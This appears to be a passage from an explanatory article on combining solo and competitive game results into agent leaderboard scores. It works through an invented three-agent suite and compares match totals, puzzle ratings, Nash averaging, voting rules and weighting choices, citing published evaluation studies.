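The drawback of match totals is greatest when two agents are nearly equal. Suppose the puzzle scores are success rates over 25 episodes, and the true rates are 0.45 for B and 0.40 for C. C would still finish ahead of B about 31% of the time, which would lower B's match total from 0.700 to 0.533 and raise C's from 0.333 to 0.500. In the plain average, a change of 0.05 in one measured puzzle score moves the total by only 0.017.

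Converting solo scores into matches also makes them depend on which other agents took the test. C's maze score of 0.45 is worth 0.5 when C beats A but not the one other agent. If three more agents join and score 0.48, C beats only one of five, and the same score is worth 0.2. Before the conversion, the puzzle and maze scores were the parts of the total that did not depend on the other agents.

### Rating a puzzle as if it were a player

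Another way to put solo and competitive results on one scale is to give each puzzle its own rating. Solving a puzzle counts as a win against it, and failing counts as a loss. Hard puzzles end up with high ratings, and the usual rating formula gives the chance that an agent will solve a given puzzle. Chess websites such as Lichess rate their practice puzzles this way, and the Rasch model in educational testing similarly places pupils and exam questions on one scale. Agents do not all have to attempt the same puzzles, which is useful when episodes are expensive to run.

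The method assumes that one number describes an agent's strength against both puzzles and rivals. The invented suite violates this assumption because its results are non-transitive when the puzzle is treated as a player. Agent A solves the puzzle 90% of the time, agent B fails it 55% of the time, and B beats A 65% of the time.

A Bradley-Terry fit, with the same number of games for every pairing, gives the following ratings when the average is set to 0:

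| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Maze | 40 |
| B | 21 |
| A | 14 |
| C | −21 |
| Puzzle | −54 |

These ratings predict that A will solve the puzzle 60% of the time, but it actually solves it 90% of the time. They also predict that A will beat B in 49% of their games, but A wins only 35%. The ratings put B ahead of A because they average out A's unusual combination of strong puzzle solving and weak play against B.

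The fit also contains hidden weights. Each agent plays two solo opponents, the puzzle and the maze, and two rival agents, so the duels supply half the evidence. Since all three agents follow the same schedule, the fit ranks them by total wins, as would a plain average with half the weight on the duels. If the designers added nine more puzzles like the first, A would come out far ahead, so the number of puzzles acts as a weight even though nobody chose it as one.

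Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which weights tasks using an imaginary game where one player picks agents to get a high score and the other picks tasks to keep the score low. The second player's best strategy gives the task weights, and agents are ranked by their average scores under those weights. Adding copies of an existing task does not change the results, because the copies share the original's weight.

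In the invented suite, Nash averaging puts 82% of the weight on the maze, 18% on the puzzle and none on the duels. Agents A and B tie at 0.491, and C gets 0.441. The duels get no weight because no agent scores higher on the maze than in the duels, so a player choosing tasks to keep scores down never needs to choose duels.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, found the same behaviour in real data. They applied Nash averaging to eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. All the weight fell on four games, and four programs tied for first place. When they added a random player and a human, the weight moved to four games, only one of which had received weight before. On AgentBench, a suite of eight tasks for language models, two tasks received all the weight. The larger share, 86.5%, went to the only task that GPT-4 did not win, and GPT-4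 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Nash averaging ranks agents by how well they perform when an adversary chooses the tests. Few leaderboard readers want to know this, and the method discards most of the episodes that the designers ran.

### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues propose treating each task as a voter. Every task ranks the agents by their scores on it, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The invented suite supplies three votes:

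| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Puzzle | A, B, C |
| Maze | B, C, A |
| Duel | B, C, A |

B ranks above A in two of the three votes and above C in all three. This makes B the Condorcet winner, the agent that beats every other in head-to-head counts. C ranks above A in two of the three votes, so the full ranking is B, C, A, with the leader on the plain average in last place.

Voting needs no normalisation, and the designers set the weights by giving some tasks more votes. For A to win, the puzzle would need more votes than the maze and the duels together. A newcomer that finishes last everywhere doesn't change the head-to-head counts between existing agents. But voting discards margins, as matches do, and Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that the scores their method ignores may carry useful information.

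Voting rules also differ among themselves in what they reward. With the random player and the human included, the Atari data produced these positions:

| Voting rule | How it works | Rainbow, a trained program | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | 2nd | 1st |
| Approval | Counts places in the top three | 1st | 3rd |
| Borda | Gives more points for each higher place | 1st | 6th |
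| Copeland | Counts rivals beaten head to head | 1st | 7th |

The human had the best score in 19 games and Rainbow in 11, but the human also did badly in many others. Plurality ranks agents by the number of games in which they score best, while Borda favours an agent that does fairly well in all of them.

No fixed rule can both always elect the Condorcet winner and guarantee that, when two separate groups of tasks agree on a winner, the combined group will choose it too. Lanctot and colleagues favour a method called maximal lotteries, which avoids this conflict by returning probabilities. It gives each agent a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in the head-to-head counts. If there is a clear Condorcet winner, that agent gets probability 1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets one-third, so the result shows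 a cycle that a rating would hide.

Voting methods assume that most agents have been compared with one another. In a pool where many pairs have never met, some rules simply favour agents that appear in more votes. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, designed a rating method for sparse data. Each agent a has a rating θₐ, usually between 0 and 100. Whenever a vote ranks a above b, the method adds a penalty:

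penalty = 1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ))

The penalty is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's and close to 1 if it is well below. The constant τ sets how quickly the penalty changes between the two. A program adjusts the ratings to minimize the total penalty, which amounts to looking for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. A fitted Elo rating uses a penalty that keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so it reflects how lopsided the results are.

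In an example from the 2024 paper, three agents rank A, B, C on two tasks and C, A, B on three others. C beats each of the other agents on three of the five tasks, so it is the Condorcet winner, and the new method puts it first. Elo puts A first because A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six. Lanctot and colleagues count this as a failure of Elo, but whether it is one depends on what a reader wants. C is best on three tasks and worst on the other two, while A is never worse than second.

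They also tested how well rankings predict results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy among 52,958 people. Each game has seven players and therefore 21 pairs. When fitted to part of the data, the new method's ranking put an average of 8.10 pairs in the wrong order per new game, a small improvement on Elo's 8.34. Guessing would give 10.5. In simulated tournaments, the new method was the most accurate when at least 59% of the pairs had never met.

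The new ratings determine only the order of the agents, so a 50-point gap doesn't correspond to a particular probability of winning. The search for the best ratings can also get stuck. On the largest voting datasets, which have more than 500 candidates, it ranked the Condorcet winner first only 56% of the time when there was one. Few game suites have that many agents, and the method did well with eight in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*.

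### Separate scores with no total

The table collects the totals for the invented suite, without D.

| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, one-third per game | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.450 | A, B, C |
| Plain average, half the weight on duels | 0.525 | 0.538 | 0.463 | B, A, C |
| Solo comparisons as matches | 0.467 | 0.700 | 0.333 | B, A, C |
| Puzzle and maze rated as players | 14 | 21 | −21 | B, A, C |
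| Nash averaging | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.441 | A and B tied, then C |
| Voting (rivals beaten head to head) | 0 | 2 | 1 | B, C, A |

B is above C in every row because it is better at the puzzle, the maze and the duels, and no sensible method can reverse that. The methods differ only in where they rank A, which is far better than the others at one game and the worst at the other two. Showing the three games' scores in separate columns would have made all of this clear without any choice of weights.

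Separate scores show what each agent is good at, and they don't require deciding how many won games a solved maze is worth. Each score still needs a sound scale, so a duel score has to come with a list of opponents. OmniGameArena takes this approach, averaging only its solo games and reporting win rates for the competitive ones.

Separate scores can show differences that a total removes. *M3-BENCH* gives each model three scores per game, for its actions, its stated reasoning and its messages to other players. In a simplified form of poker, GPT-5 pro scored 88, 92 and 60, and Grok-4.1 scored 86, 83 and 71. Both average 80, but Grok-4.1 scored 11 points higher on its messages, which would matter to someone choosing a model to negotiate with customers.

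Separate scores often don't show which agent is best for mixed work, because anyone choosing one must still weigh A's puzzle result against B's duels. With ten or forty columns, almost every agent will be best at something, and comparisons like the one between B and C become rare.

### Weights as a decision about what matters

Giving every game the same weight is also a choice. In the invented suite, weighting each game equally makes solo play two-thirds of the total and puts A first. Weighting solo and competitive play equally makes the duels half of the total and puts B first. Both rules sound neutral, but the right one depends on whether the suite's users care as much about facing an opponent as about solving a problem alone, which the results cannot show.

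The DSGBench totals show how much a combined score can depend on its weights. Tang and colleagues score models on five abilities and publish a weighted sum. The totals fit weights of 25% for strategic planning, 15% for team collaboration and 20% for each of the other three abilities. The table gives the top three models' totals under those weights and two alternatives.

| Model | Published weights | Equal weights | Planning and collaboration weights swapped |
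|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.16 | 53.64 | 51.12 |
| GPT-4o | 54.10 | 53.09 | 52.07 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 53.75 | 52.49 | 51.24 |

Most of Gemini's lead comes from the extra weight for planning, the only one of the five abilities in which it came first. With equal weights, the lead shrinks from 2.06 points to 0.55. With planning at 15% and collaboration at 25%, GPT-4o leads and Gemini is third. The published standard deviations of the totals are between 1.1 and 1.7 points, so the leaders were close in any case.

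Weights matter less when agents that score well in one column tend to score well in the others. *M3-BENCH* recalculated its ranking with four other sets of weights on actions, reasoning and communication. The top three models stayed the same each time, and no set reordered more than about 7.5% of the pairs of models. A designer can run this check without running new games.

Some weights are value judgments about how an agent should behave. For a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the suite's score for actions has four equal parts:

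- how often the agent cooperates
- how seldom it exploits a cooperative partner
- how much of the possible payoff it earns
- how often both players cooperate

An agent that always defects against a partner who always cooperates gets the highest payoff in the game, but its score cannot exceed 0.25. The scoring therefore penalises the agent for following its prompt, which tells it to maximise its own total payoff, though the designers may well be right to value cooperation.

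### Whether to publish a total

A total score averages out much of the noise in single games and gives people who can't study forty columns somewhere to start. A formula fixed before the results come in also limits selective reporting. Without one, each company can advertise the game its model won, and other people will compute their own totals with weights they may not state.

The case against a single total score is strongest for suites that mix solo and competitive play. A total suggests that the suite measures one general ability, and A's results show how wrong that can be. The total also depends on reference scores and game counts that most readers never see. If the competitive results come from a pool of agents, the total can change when other agents join, which makes it useless for tracking progress over time.

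Designers can solve the pool problem in practice by using fixed opponents or a frozen mixture for the contest part of the total and publishing ratings among the models separately. They can't settle the choice of weights this way, but they can report how much it affects the ranking. For the invented suite, designers could state on the leaderboard that A leads as long as the duels make up less than 47% of the total and the two solo games share the rest equally, and that B leads above that point. Readers who care mostly about contests could then see that B suits them better, even if A leads the published ranking.
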